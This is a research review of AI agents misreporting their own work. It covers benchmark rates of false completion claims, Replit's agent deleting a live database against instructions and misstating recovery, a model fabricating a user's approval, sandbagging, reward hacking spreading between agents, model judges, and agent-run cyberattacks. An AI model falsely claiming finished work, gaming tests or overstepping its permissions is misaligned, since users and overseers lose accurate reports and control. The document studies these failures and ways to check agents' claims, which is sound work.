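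One possible reason is that the main agent sees only what its subagents send back. The study quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". The main agent's report is then partly secondhand, and its own part of the transcript may lack the evidence needed to correct it.

### How far these rates apply

The researchers developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus models, which may have biased the results against those models. They also made the collections large and scattered the evidence across files because simpler collections did not reliably produce overclaiming. The 67.9% and 80.4% rates therefore describe long, tedious reviews rather than agents' work in general.

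A program measured which files each agent had touched, but classifying the reports required a model's judgment. To test the classification, Claude Opus 4.8 judged each of the 774 incomplete reviews eight times. All eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of the reviews, and most disagreements were about whether a report had claimed full coverage or merely failed to mention the gap. This agreement shows that the judge is consistent but not that it is right, so a comparison with human readers would be stronger evidence. Still, the judge was given the list of untouched files and only had to decide what the report said about coverage, which is much easier than finding the gap.

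### Reports that developers caught

Agents in ordinary use misreport their work too, though it's harder to measure how often. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents between September 2024 and April 2026. They used GPT-5.4 to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done, and a second pass removed those that the conversation did not support. Two human experts reviewed a sample of the remaining episodes and judged 93% of them genuine.

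Agents misreported the status of their own work in 22.58% of the 16,118 episodes, or about 3,600. At most 18% of the sessions therefore contained a misreport that the method identified. Typically, the agent said that an upload, test or deployment had succeeded, and the developer's next message showed that it hadn't.

The true number of misreports could be much higher, because a developer who believed a false report would have had no reason to object. OverclaimBench measures the kind of false report that is hardest for a user to notice. A developer can discover a broken button by clicking it, but a reader can't tell from an agent's brief that the agent skipped 46 files.

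Misreporting made up a growing share of the episodes even as episodes of all kinds became less frequent. This may reflect a change in the mix of agents rather than a decline in their honesty. Misreporting made up 26.66% of episodes with command-line agents, which developers usually leave to do larger pieces of work, compared with 20.36% for agents built into code editors. The later months contain more command-line sessions. Within each group, the increase was too small to rule out chance.

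Agents seldom corrected themselves. Of the 1,504 episodes of all kinds whose resolution was visible in the conversation, the agent fixed the problem unprompted in 3% and only after the developer objected in 91%.

### A deleted database

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025), Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable" in a post reproduced by SFist (2025).

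The agent admitted deleting the data but overstated the damage. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent told Lemkin a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. In posts quoted by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that he had been told all versions of the database were gone, then added, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." Fortune instead says he recovered the data manually, but in both accounts the data was recoverable.

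Lemkin could have checked the claim without relying on the agent. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation said a rollback also reversed database changes.

The agent later said it had "panicked". This is only another account from the same source, and it doesn't explain the false statement about the rollback. Fortune reports that Lemkin thought the agent might have made the statement up or not known about the recovery options. The published posts don't show which it was.

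### What the developers measure

AI developers now test for false reports before releasing a model and publish some of the results in system cards, the documents that describe a model's capabilities and risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of whether models mislead users in their final message about a coding task, for example by falsely claiming to have verified something or to still be working in the background. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol did so four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In a second test, a search tool the model needed was unavailable, and Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra.

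These are large improvements, but they don't show how often Astra misreports its work in ordinary use, because OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and left out the standard instructions its products use to discourage it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, states that the model is less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it has finished a task. Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use still found rare but more troubling cases. In one, the model needed a user's explicit approval before deleting something, and it supplied a quotation that the user had never written. Anthropic reports detecting the model working around restrictions like this in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, a figure that excludes any cases the monitoring missed.

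Results from one test may be a poor guide to results on another. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a company blog's summary of an earlier Anthropic system card, reports that Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its coding work 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. In OverclaimBench, 40 of Fable 5's 100 reports were misleading. Both figures can be right because the tasks differ, but a company that wants an agent for long document reviews would learn more from the OverclaimBench result.

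### Why agents overclaim

Training probably explains much of the inaccuracy in agents' reports. Reinforcement learning often gives one score to a whole run, and the grader may be given little beyond the final result. If a model scores lower for admitting a gap than for claiming its work is complete, training will teach it to claim completeness. According to the OverclaimBench study, OpenAI blamed graders of this kind for false claims that its 2025 model o3 made about its own actions.

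An agent can learn to claim work it didn't do even if training never rewards a false claim. Suppose every training task is short enough that the agent always finishes it. "I read all the files" is then always true, so the reward never distinguishes between doing the work and saying it was done. The difference appears only when the agent gets a task long enough to give it a reason to skip some of the work.

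OpenAI responded to o3's false claims by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, and 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench were misleading. Without versions of these models trained the old way for comparison, nobody can say how much the change helped. But learning to admit that a task is impossible evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will admit it stopped early.

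Another possibility is that agents lose track of what they have done. This could explain a false claim of full review from an agent that opened 175 of 221 files, but it is a poor explanation for one from an agent that opened one proof out of 240. If losing count were the main cause, false claims should be concentrated among near-complete reviews. In OverclaimBench, however, agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a full review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. OverclaimBench also found no sign that more capable models from the same developer were less misleading when they left files unread.

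*BAITBENCH* (2026) offers more direct evidence that agents often have the relevant information. It gave agents machine-learning tasks containing shortcuts that would raise their scores without solving the real problem. Two AI judges agreed that agents had exploited a shortcut in 681 runs. In 291 of these (42.7%), the agent identified the shortcut in its own writing but presented it as a successful strategy. Another model classified these runs, so the exact percentage is uncertain, but a failure to notice the shortcut can't explain those cases.

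Agents may also write the report that usually follows a finished job, whether or not they finished it. OverclaimBench gave a model one defective proof and asked for the usual sign-off. Some of the reports approved the proof and restated the faulty step in its correct form, as though the file had contained the standard argument. They also said that every step came with a justification, although the faulty step was the only one without one. An agent's false claim to have read every file could arise in the same way, since most careful human reviewers could truthfully say this in their reports.

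This would fit the Replit case better than a drive to look successful would, because telling a customer that his data is gone for good makes the agent look worse. The explanations also overlap, since training that rewards convincing reports would teach a model to write in the style of finished work, which it might then do without checking the text against its record. One way to separate them is to ask the model again in a setting where it gains nothing by looking successful.

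### Training models to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answered, a further message asked it for a "confession", in which it had to list the instructions it should have followed, say whether it had followed each one, and note anything it was unsure about.

During training, a separate model scored the confession for honesty alone, and the score had no effect on the reward for the original answer. A model that had cheated could therefore keep any reward it got by cheating and earn another for admitting it.

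In one experiment, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, regardless of its actual length. The grader, a rather weak model, often accepted these labels, and it accepted more incorrect answers as training went on. The same grader scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate, until they disclosed nearly all of the model's failures.

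*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a grader that is easy to fool can still reward honesty. Suppose a coding problem is so hard that a genuine attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance, so the trick gets more reward on average. A lie in the confession might also fool the grader half the time. But the model can easily admit the trick and point to the line of code where it used it. If this convinces the grader more than half the time, honesty in the confession gets more reward on average than lying.

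This avoids the collapse into always answering yes that Dash and colleagues saw. A confession of full compliance earns no extra reward by itself, because a separate grader has to judge it honest.

Some of the improvement in the letter-writing experiment might have happened without the confession reward, because a model that learns a trick may also get better at recognising it. The result therefore shows that training a model to cheat need not make its confessions worse, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from that reward.

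In tests designed to provoke misbehavior, OpenAI reports an average false-negative rate of 4.4%, meaning that the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. The share of misbehavior that went unconfessed depends on how often the model misbehaved. If it misbehaved in 200 of 1,000 cases and failed to confess in 44 of them, it would have concealed or overlooked 22% of its misbehavior. If it misbehaved in 600 cases, the same 44 would be about 7%.

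Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had behaved well, its confessions changed little. When it had misbehaved, it more often stated that it had broken an instruction and less often said it was unsure. Results appeared to get worse on one test, in which the model was told that a score above 50% would prevent its release, and some models then gave wrong answers on purpose. After training, the model often admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay under the limit. Barak and colleagues consider most of these cases borderline, but the missing reason would matter more than the wrong answers to anyone relying on the account.

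In another comparison, a second model looked for signs of particular influences on an answer, using the first model's confession, its written reasoning, or both. The reasoning was more useful in many of the tests, although adding the confession sometimes helped. A confession follows a fixed list of questions, so it may leave out problems the questions don't cover.

According to OpenAI, most failures to confess came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model did not realise it had made a mistake. Confession is therefore best suited to misbehaviour that the model can recognise, which may include many of the BaitBench cases. It would help less with an agent that wrongly believed it had read every file, because the agent would repeat the error in its confession. Asking OverclaimBench's agents for confessions and comparing them with the tool logs would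 show how many of their false claims they recognised as false and how many they believed.

An admission is also easier to check than a denial. An agent that admits skipping 46 files can name them, and anyone with the log can confirm that it never opened them. If the agent says it skipped nothing, they have to go through the whole log to check.

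## Checking an agent's report against system state, records and a second model

When an agent reports that it has paid an invoice, the company using it can query the payment system, look in the agent's log for the call that made the payment, or give the log to another model and ask whether the agent did the job. These checks use different evidence, so they miss different errors.

### Querying the system state

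A check of system state needs a postcondition, a precise statement of what must be true once the task is done. A program queries the database or machine and compares the result with the postcondition, without reading the agent's report.

Suppose an agent has to pay invoice 4417, for $250, and the payment tool returns a timeout error. The payment may have failed, or it may have gone through and only the confirmation was lost. If the agent reports failure, it may be wrong, and if it tries again, it may pay twice. The postcondition is that the payment system holds exactly one completed payment of $250 to the right supplier for invoice 4417. If a query finds that payment, the agent should stop and report success. If the query finds none and the payment system is still processing recent requests, the result is unknown, and the agent should wait and query again. If the query finds none and no requests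 are still being processed, the agent can retry the payment.

The wording of the postcondition matters because "A payment for invoice 4417 exists" would still be true if the agent had paid twice or paid only $25.

Better reasoning can't replace querying the system. As Wang explains in *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), the agent sees the same timeout whether or not the payment went through, but the right next step depends on which happened. No rule based only on what the agent has seen can guarantee the right step in both cases. One remedy is to let the agent check whether the payment went through. Another is to make a retry harmless, for example with an idempotency key, an identifier that the agent sends with every attempt at the same payment so that the system carries it out only once.

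Wang tested three models on simulated tasks in which the tools sometimes reported the wrong outcome. Each model attempted the same tasks with and without access to a postcondition check, which gave 144 matched pairs of runs. The check reduced the share of runs that ended in an incorrect final claim by 28 percentage points. The reduction was 48 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 35 points for Qwen 3.7 Plus and zero for GPT-5.6 Sol, which reported cautiously enough to avoid these errors without the check. This caution may not extend to other work, since the same GPT model gave misleading reports of nearly all its incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench. Wang caused the tool faults deliberately, so the results don't show how often tools misreport in ordinary use.

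Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, put a small program between an agent and its tools. When an error left it unclear whether an action had taken effect, the program checked and allowed a retry only if it had not. One task was to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. When simulated faults were frequent, the program cut the share of runs with a duplicated action from 72% to 20% on the customer task and from 76% to 20% on the invoice task.

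The comparison makes the program look somewhat better than it is, because the unchecked agent was instructed to retry without looking at the system state. Each percentage also comes from only 25 runs. In a separate trial, an agent that checked but never retried did about as well as one that checked and retried when necessary, which suggests that most of the benefit came from checking.

The checked agent still duplicated an action in a fifth of its runs, yet it scored 100% for success on the customer task. The postcondition that Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues give for that task covers the account's status and activation time but not the number of welcome messages. Someone has to write a postcondition for every kind of task, and the check can find only the problems that person thought of. The check can also give a wrong result if its query reads an out-of-date copy of the data, which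 many large databases allow for a short time after a change.

Even a complete postcondition checks only the result. An agent that skipped a required approval may still leave the database in the correct state. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) cites a study by Cao and colleagues, which found that between 27% and 78% of the customer-service runs a benchmark had counted as successes broke a procedural rule, depending on the model.

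### Comparing each claim with the record

To find a skipped approval, a checker has to look at how the agent reached the result. It splits the report into separate claims, works out what the record would contain if each claim were true, and looks for that evidence. For example, "I ran the tests and they all passed" requires a call that ran the tests after the last code edit, and output with no failures. The checker can then mark each claim as supported, contradicted or without evidence either way.

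*GAMMA* (Liu, Lin et al., 2026) builds a comparison like this into the memory of a simulated robot arm. The robot's tasks depend on earlier events, such as which buttons it has already pressed. One model processes the camera images and proposes short notes about what has happened, and another reads only the notes and chooses the next step. Before a note takes effect, an ordinary program compares it with the objects detected in the images. The program can admit the note, hold it back until evidence appears, correct the position it gives for an object, or reject it.

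In one run, the model proposed a note saying that the robot had pressed the first button, but the button was still visible. The program held the note back and the robot tried again. The program accepted the note once the button had disappeared under the gripper. On one set of button tasks, the robot succeeded 84.4% of the time when the program could hold notes back and 56.7% when it couldn't. Liu and colleagues found that the model tended to report an action as complete when it usually happens, whether or not the images showed it. Agents that write the usual sign-off for work they haven't finished may be doing something similar.

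Across all 16 tasks, the checks raised average success from 51.2% to 66.0%. With a much smaller model, which made more mistakes, they raised it from 32.3% to 57.4%. But some of this improvement came from replacing the model's claims rather than checking them. The model could judge the direction of a drawn stroke no better than chance, so the program worked out the direction itself and rejected whatever the model proposed. When the system with the larger model could not reject notes, it lost 10.9 of the 14.8 points it had gained.

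The checks also share a source of error with the model they check. Both rely on the same software to detect objects, so both miss any object that the software misses.

Software repairs leave evidence in the code. Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, audited announcements that a coordinating agent had sent to the other agents on a live platform. The announcements included ten claims of a specific repair to a specific file, and Lei and Lei searched each file for the code that the repair should have added. Four of the ten claims failed this check.

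Those four failures are weaker evidence of false reporting than they seem, because the code existed in all ten cases. In two of the four, it was in a different file from the one the agent had named. In the third, it was in a file with the right name but in a folder outside the search. In the fourth, Lei and Lei later found the code within the area they had searched and could not reproduce their own verdict. The audit mostly found wrong or ambiguous locations. It did not include running the code, so it can't establish whether any of the repairs worked.

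Ten claims from one system are little evidence about other agents. Even if they were a random sample, a 40% failure rate would be compatible with a true rate from 12% to 74%. Lei and Lei also checked their own platform, and one of them operates the account that made the announcements. Their unreproducible verdict still shows why a checker should record exactly what it looked for, so that someone else can verify its work.

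A checker who compares a report's claims with the record will miss what the report leaves out, unless they also work through a list of what the task required.

Many claims are also too loosely worded for a program to match to a log. If an agent writes that it "reviewed the main risks", someone has to decide which calls would count as a review. People often leave that decision to another language model, so the check depends on that model's judgment as well as on the record. The model that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used for this accepted well over half of the unsupported claims.

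### Asking a second model whether the task is done

A model judge usually receives the task and the transcript and returns a verdict on whether the agent succeeded, sometimes with a confidence level. Advani examined how well such judges recognise false success, in which an agent reports that a task is complete when the system state shows it isn't.

Most of the data came from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents deal with simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. Models from eight families made 9,876 attempts, of which 1,730 failed, judging by the final state of the database. Advani sorted the failures by the wording of the agent's last message. The agent claimed success in 616 (36%) and admitted failure or handed the customer over in 44%, and the rest were unclear. A person who read 200 of the transcripts agreed with the labels on 91.5% of them.

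False success made up 45% of the failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the shop tasks, though Advani elsewhere gives a range of 44% to 52%. It made up only 3% in the phone company's tasks, where the simulated customer can check the agent's work and say before the conversation ends if the phone still has no signal. The airline and shop customers have to take the agent's word that, for example, a refund is coming.

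This result is encouraging for independent checking, but Advani rightly treats it as a hypothesis. Only one group of tasks had this feature, that group had only 15 false successes, and fixing a phone differs from changing a flight in other ways.

The rate was much higher in AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to use simulated email, payment and shopping apps. When these agents finish, they record either success or failure in a database, so nobody has to interpret their wording. Agents recorded success in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs that had such a record. That figure covers only two of the four agent designs, because the other two recorded success every time they finished. The models were also old, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.

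These percentages are shares of failures, but someone reading a report of success needs to know how likely it is to be false. In tau2-bench, 8,146 runs succeeded. If all of them ended with a claim of success, about 7% of all success claims were false. In the two AppWorld designs, about 71% were false. A reader could reasonably accept most tau2-bench reports of success without a check, but would do better to assume that an AppWorld report of success was wrong.

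To test model judges, Advani gave five models a sample of the tau2-bench transcripts, with several sets of instructions. The score is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. A perfect judge would score 1, and random guessing would score 0.5. The best result was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Giving the judges the full task specification, including the actions the agent should have taken, didn't improve on this.

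The judges seem to have treated confident language as evidence. Advani compared false successes with honest failures, so the agent had completed none of the tasks in this comparison. The judges still rated completion an average of 0.27 to 0.36 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, when a run ended with phrases such as "successfully" than when it ended with an admission of failure.

But confident language can't be the whole explanation. Removing the agent's closing message raised Sonnet's score only from 0.58 to 0.64. Advani also rewrote admissions of failure as confident claims of success, and two judges each changed their verdicts in only 11 of 45 cases. It may be hard for judges to work out from a long transcript what the database should contain, even without a confident claim of success.

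Advani's other evidence against judges is less convincing. On AppWorld, the best judge scored 0.54 at classifying whether the agent had completed its task, but every run in that sample had failed. A perfect judge would have labeled every run a failure and scored 0.5.

A simple classifier that looks for telltale words and phrases scored 0.83 on tau2-bench tasks it had not seen before. Advani reports that when the classifier flagged a tenth of runs for human review, it found 72% of the false successes, while the best judge found 13%. This comparison is unfair to the judge, because the reported figures imply that nearly half of its runs were false successes, compared with about 7% of the classifier's. Even a perfect judge that flagged a tenth of those runs could have found only about a fifth of the false successes. The scores of 0.83 for the classifier and 0.64 for the judge don't depend on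 the share of false successes, so they are a better guide to the gap. The classifier needs training examples from the kind of work it will check. When Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on shop tasks, or the reverse, its score fell to about 0.67.

People also use model judges to decide whether an agent behaved safely. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by AI safety institutes and other government bodies in which two models judged agents faced with attempted fraud and requests that could leak private information. The tasks were in English and eight other languages. Depending on the language, the larger judge disagreed with human annotators on 15% to 36% of runs, and the smaller one on 23% to 41%. The judges were usually more lenient than the humans, although both were stricter in Mandarin Chinese.

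Some of the disagreements were mistakes by the judges. In one task, the user told the agent to move money from stolen accounts, and the judges classified the request as harmless. In another, a judge noted that the agent had started on a harmful task, then recorded an "outright refusal". Other disagreements depended on what counted as failure. When an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, the humans counted a failure and some judges counted a pass. Human annotators sometimes disagreed with one another, so these rates overstate how often the judges were wrong.

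### Whether the second model is independent

The least independent judge is the agent itself, asked at the end of the conversation in which it did the work.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested how much this matters by having models rate the same action in different settings. In a fresh conversation, the models distinguished working code patches from broken ones almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 on the scale that Advani uses. When a model wrote and rated a patch in the same response, the score fell to 0.89, mainly because broken patches received higher ratings. In another test, some models followed a malicious instruction hidden in the files they were editing. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve the resulting patch when it appeared as the model's own work.

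Telling a model that it had written a patch made little difference. The bias appeared when the patch was in the conversation as the model's own earlier output, and putting the patch in a fresh conversation largely avoided it. Developers could easily miss the problem because they often test a checker on a fixed set of examples that other models or people wrote. When Khullar and colleagues tested on such a set, the score stayed at 0.99.

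Using a fresh conversation is an easy way to improve the check, but it doesn't remove mistakes the model would make again, as Jin and colleagues' results on medical images show.

Choosing a judge from another developer gives more separation and helps with checking answers. But a 1986 experiment showed that programmers who work entirely separately can still make the same mistakes. At the time, engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having several teams write the same program and using the majority's output. Some also proposed testing programs by running two versions on many inputs and assuming the output was right whenever they agreed. Both methods depend on the versions failing independently.

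In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students could not discuss the project with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it counted as finished. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared their output with that of a separate, heavily tested program.

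Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. But on some tests, as many as eight failed together. If each program had failed independently on 1% of tests, more often than any of them actually did, the chance of eight or more failing on a given test would have been about one in five billion. The students had shared no code, but they gave surprisingly similar answers when Knight and Leveson asked them which parts of the problem were hardest.

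Supporters of the method disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of describing it inaccurately. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Hatton later repeated part of the work and also found that failures were not independent. Hatton still argued that several versions can be more reliable than one. Several model judges can probably also be more reliable than one, although language models learn from much of the same text and may well have more in common than the students did.

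### When an accepted cheat spreads

Agents that work together can lose some of their initial independence. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if a task was impossible. An agent cheated if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test.

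Most of the experiments used a single model, GPT-5.6-luna. Working alone, it cheated 7% of the time. In teams, agents could read their teammates' earlier submissions and see which ones an automatic check had accepted for passing the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated themselves, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The faulty test was a check of system state, and its mistake spread through the team because every agent could see the results.

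Vaid then replaced the automatic check with a reviewer that read the code. The reviewer ran on the same model as the agents, yet it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, a false acceptance rate of about 0.6%. So two copies of a model don't always share an error. A model that readily copies a cheat while trying to finish a task may recognise it when its only job is to review. The false acceptance rate doesn't show how much honest work the reviewer would have rejected.

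Cheating still spread after the cheating submissions were caught. Agents could still read the rejected submissions, and 59 of the 172 agents that read them went on to cheat. In a related experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected work from the shared record would work better.

Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead. This may not hold for other Claude models, since Vaid cites a study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results don't show how often cheating starts or spreads in ordinary work.

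Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents can't see, and making sure that warnings from honest agents reach the team before the work is marked. In one experiment, an agent posted a warning that named the faulty test and the rule. Of the agents that received the warning, 20% cheated when the shared record contained no verdict on the cheat, compared with 82% when the record had already marked the cheat as accepted.

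## Attacks in which nobody but the agent checks its claims

A company that doubts an agent's report can check it against its own database. An attacker who sends an agent into another organisation's network usually can't check the report independently, because most of what the attacker knows about the inside of that network comes from the agent.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a case from September 2025. A group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

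Claude frequently overstated what it had found and occasionally made up data. It reported login credentials that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. Anthropic concluded that the operators had to validate every result carefully, and called this "an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks".

### How autonomous the campaign was

CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* counts at least four steps in Anthropic's diagram of the attack at which a person checked Claude's output or sent it back to do more. Anthropic doesn't dispute this. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) quotes the company's estimate of "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop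 that the campaign was "not fully automatic". He said the hardest part was the human work of building the software that directed Claude, but that without Claude the campaign would have needed a team of about ten.

The disagreement is mostly about what the percentage means. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. The person did a small share of the work, but the attack could not go ahead without that approval.

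The percentage may also be too high. Anthropic based it on the speed, volume and pattern of requests to Claude, which would not show an operator trying a reported password by hand or reading stolen files on another computer. Since the operators had to validate every result, they may have done a good deal of work that Anthropic could not see.

Some outside researchers doubted the campaign's importance. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group told Ars Technica that he refused to believe attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, said the attackers weren't inventing anything. Ars Technica questioned how useful the automation was when so few of the attacks succeeded.

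A low success rate matters less when each failure takes little of the attackers' time. Even if a person spent ten minutes reviewing the findings for every target, 30 targets would take five hours. Nobody has published how many of the same organisations a human team would have broken into, so it is unclear from the handful of successes whether Claude made the attackers more or less effective.

### What outsiders could confirm

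Almost everything publicly known about the campaign comes from Anthropic, whose model the attackers used. The company published no indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as network addresses, that let other organisations look for the same attacker. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared them privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others with which it had agreements. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but wrote that outsiders still didn't know "where the model hallucinated" or how often people had to step in.

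In SC Media's *Anthropic’s AI disclosure*, a commentary from the day after publication, Mike Bell of the security firm Suzu Labs said he was waiting for the evidence that would normally support such a claim: statements from victims, confirmation by a government and analysis by independent researchers. He considered the account technically plausible, which is much weaker than finding that it happened as described.

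Bell also quoted a peak rate of "thousands of requests per second". The current version of Anthropic's report gives thousands of requests at several per second, and only someone with Anthropic's logs could have told which was right.

Anthropic had reasons both to exaggerate the campaign and to play it down. A dramatic account draws attention to its models' abilities, and the company went on to recommend AI for cyber defence. But it also had to disclose that its safeguards had failed and that Claude had invented results. Its investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data, so even the company's own account may not be fully independent of the model.

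### Claims that the next step tests

The two kinds of error that Anthropic reported differ in how easily an attacker can discover them. An attacker finds out that a password doesn't work by trying it, but nothing in the attack reveals that a stolen document is public, because copying a public document works just as well as copying a secret one.

| The agent's claim | What tests it |
|---|---|
| These credentials work | Using them |
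| This program breaks into that system | Running it |
| That system cannot be broken into | Nothing, unless someone tries again |
| This data is secret or valuable | A knowledgeable reader, or a buyer |
| This is the organisation we were after | Nothing, because access works on the wrong one too |
| Nobody has noticed us | Nothing, until the victim responds |

Suppose an agent reports 100 sets of working credentials, but only ten work. A person who spends three minutes testing each set will need five hours to test them all. A program can do this without taking any of that person's time, so false claims hinder the attacker very little, even though the agent's report is no more reliable. If the agent instead marks 100 documents as secret and only ten are, the attacker may still need someone to spend five hours reading them.

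Trying a password has a false acceptance rate (defined in the opening section) close to zero, however convincing the agent's report is. But the evidence must come from the target, because an agent's report that "I tested the password and it works" is just another claim.

Attackers' own checks can also be wrong. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* examines files from a campaign in August and September 2026 against PaperCut, a program that organisations use to manage printing. The attackers' software recorded a success whenever it found a certain phrase, but that phrase also appeared in instructions the software had generated, so the check could pass before any connection existed. The project's notes recorded the mistake, and later versions required evidence of a real connection.

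Usually nobody tests an agent's report of failure, because no next step follows from it. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, recovered the log of a session in May 2026 in which an agent running on a DeepSeek model chose its own targets. When its attempts on one product failed, the agent estimated that probably none of the 84 systems it had listed could be exploited, and moved on. If such an estimate is too pessimistic, the attacker misses an opportunity without knowing it.

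Claims about the value of stolen data fall between the two groups, because they are tested late and the test depends on who wants the data. If stolen credentials or card numbers don't work, buyers soon tell the criminal who sold them. A spy who wants to know what a ministry is planning needs a reader who can tell a secret from something already in the newspapers. An agent can do the first reading, but its judgment of the material also needs checking.

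### Whether the obstacle has shrunk

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, states that the operating model of the 2025 campaign has spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. In most operations, agents carried out or coordinated the attack, while people set the targets and reviewed what the agents took.

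Those are two of the points in the table where carrying out the attack doesn't test the agent's claims. Attackers seem to have automated much of the work of checking access and kept people for questions that can't be settled by testing whether a connection works. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or novel, so they don't show how common this division of work is.

Several attackers built checks into their work. One criminal retested agents' findings to confirm that they gave working access before adding them to a report. Affiliates of the group ShinyHunters tested everything they found before using or selling it. A Chinese-speaking group had its agents try attack programs on its own copies of the target products. A French-speaking political activist had agents vet findings from different AI models. This last check is weaker than the others because models can share errors,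 while a test on a copy of the product doesn't rely on any model's judgment.

The PaperCut campaign shows how quickly an attack can proceed with such checks in place. According to GreyNoise, a company that monitors malicious internet traffic, the attacker started with an empty workspace on 31 August 2026 and broke into a real target in just under four hours. Over three days, hundreds of agents compromised at least 440 installations at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. The agents ran on a DeepSeek model inside Codex, OpenAI's software for running coding agents.

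The attacker achieved much less after that first break-in. GreyNoise saw the attacker gain full administrative control of the network at only 12 organisations, partly because the attacker didn't follow up every break-in. Blackpoint Cyber also found notes on 291 failures, sorted by cause so that later attempts could address each cause separately. In the largest group, 161 systems, the attack had run but the output that would have confirmed success never appeared.

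People were still involved. The notes mention a user's requests and interruptions, and GreyNoise's timeline shows that the software once asked the attacker for permission to continue. Blackpoint Cyber concluded that the campaign "is not evidence of fully autonomous exploitation". Its investigators had the attacker's files, so they could say this with more confidence than anyone outside Anthropic could in 2025. But some of those files are notes that appear to come from an AI assistant, so counts taken from them are partly an agent's account of its own work.

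There is little sign that more honest agents explain these results, although they could also have reduced the need for review. The DeepSeek model in OverclaimBench misreported most of its incomplete reviews. The attackers may have used a different model, but automatic tests of access would have made its honesty less important.

In November 2026, Google's analysts said they believed they had found the first attack with no person involved at any stage of the intrusion (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). The system watched for security fixes to widely used software, worked out what each fix revealed, wrote an attack and ran it. Data on the attackers' server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites as targets.

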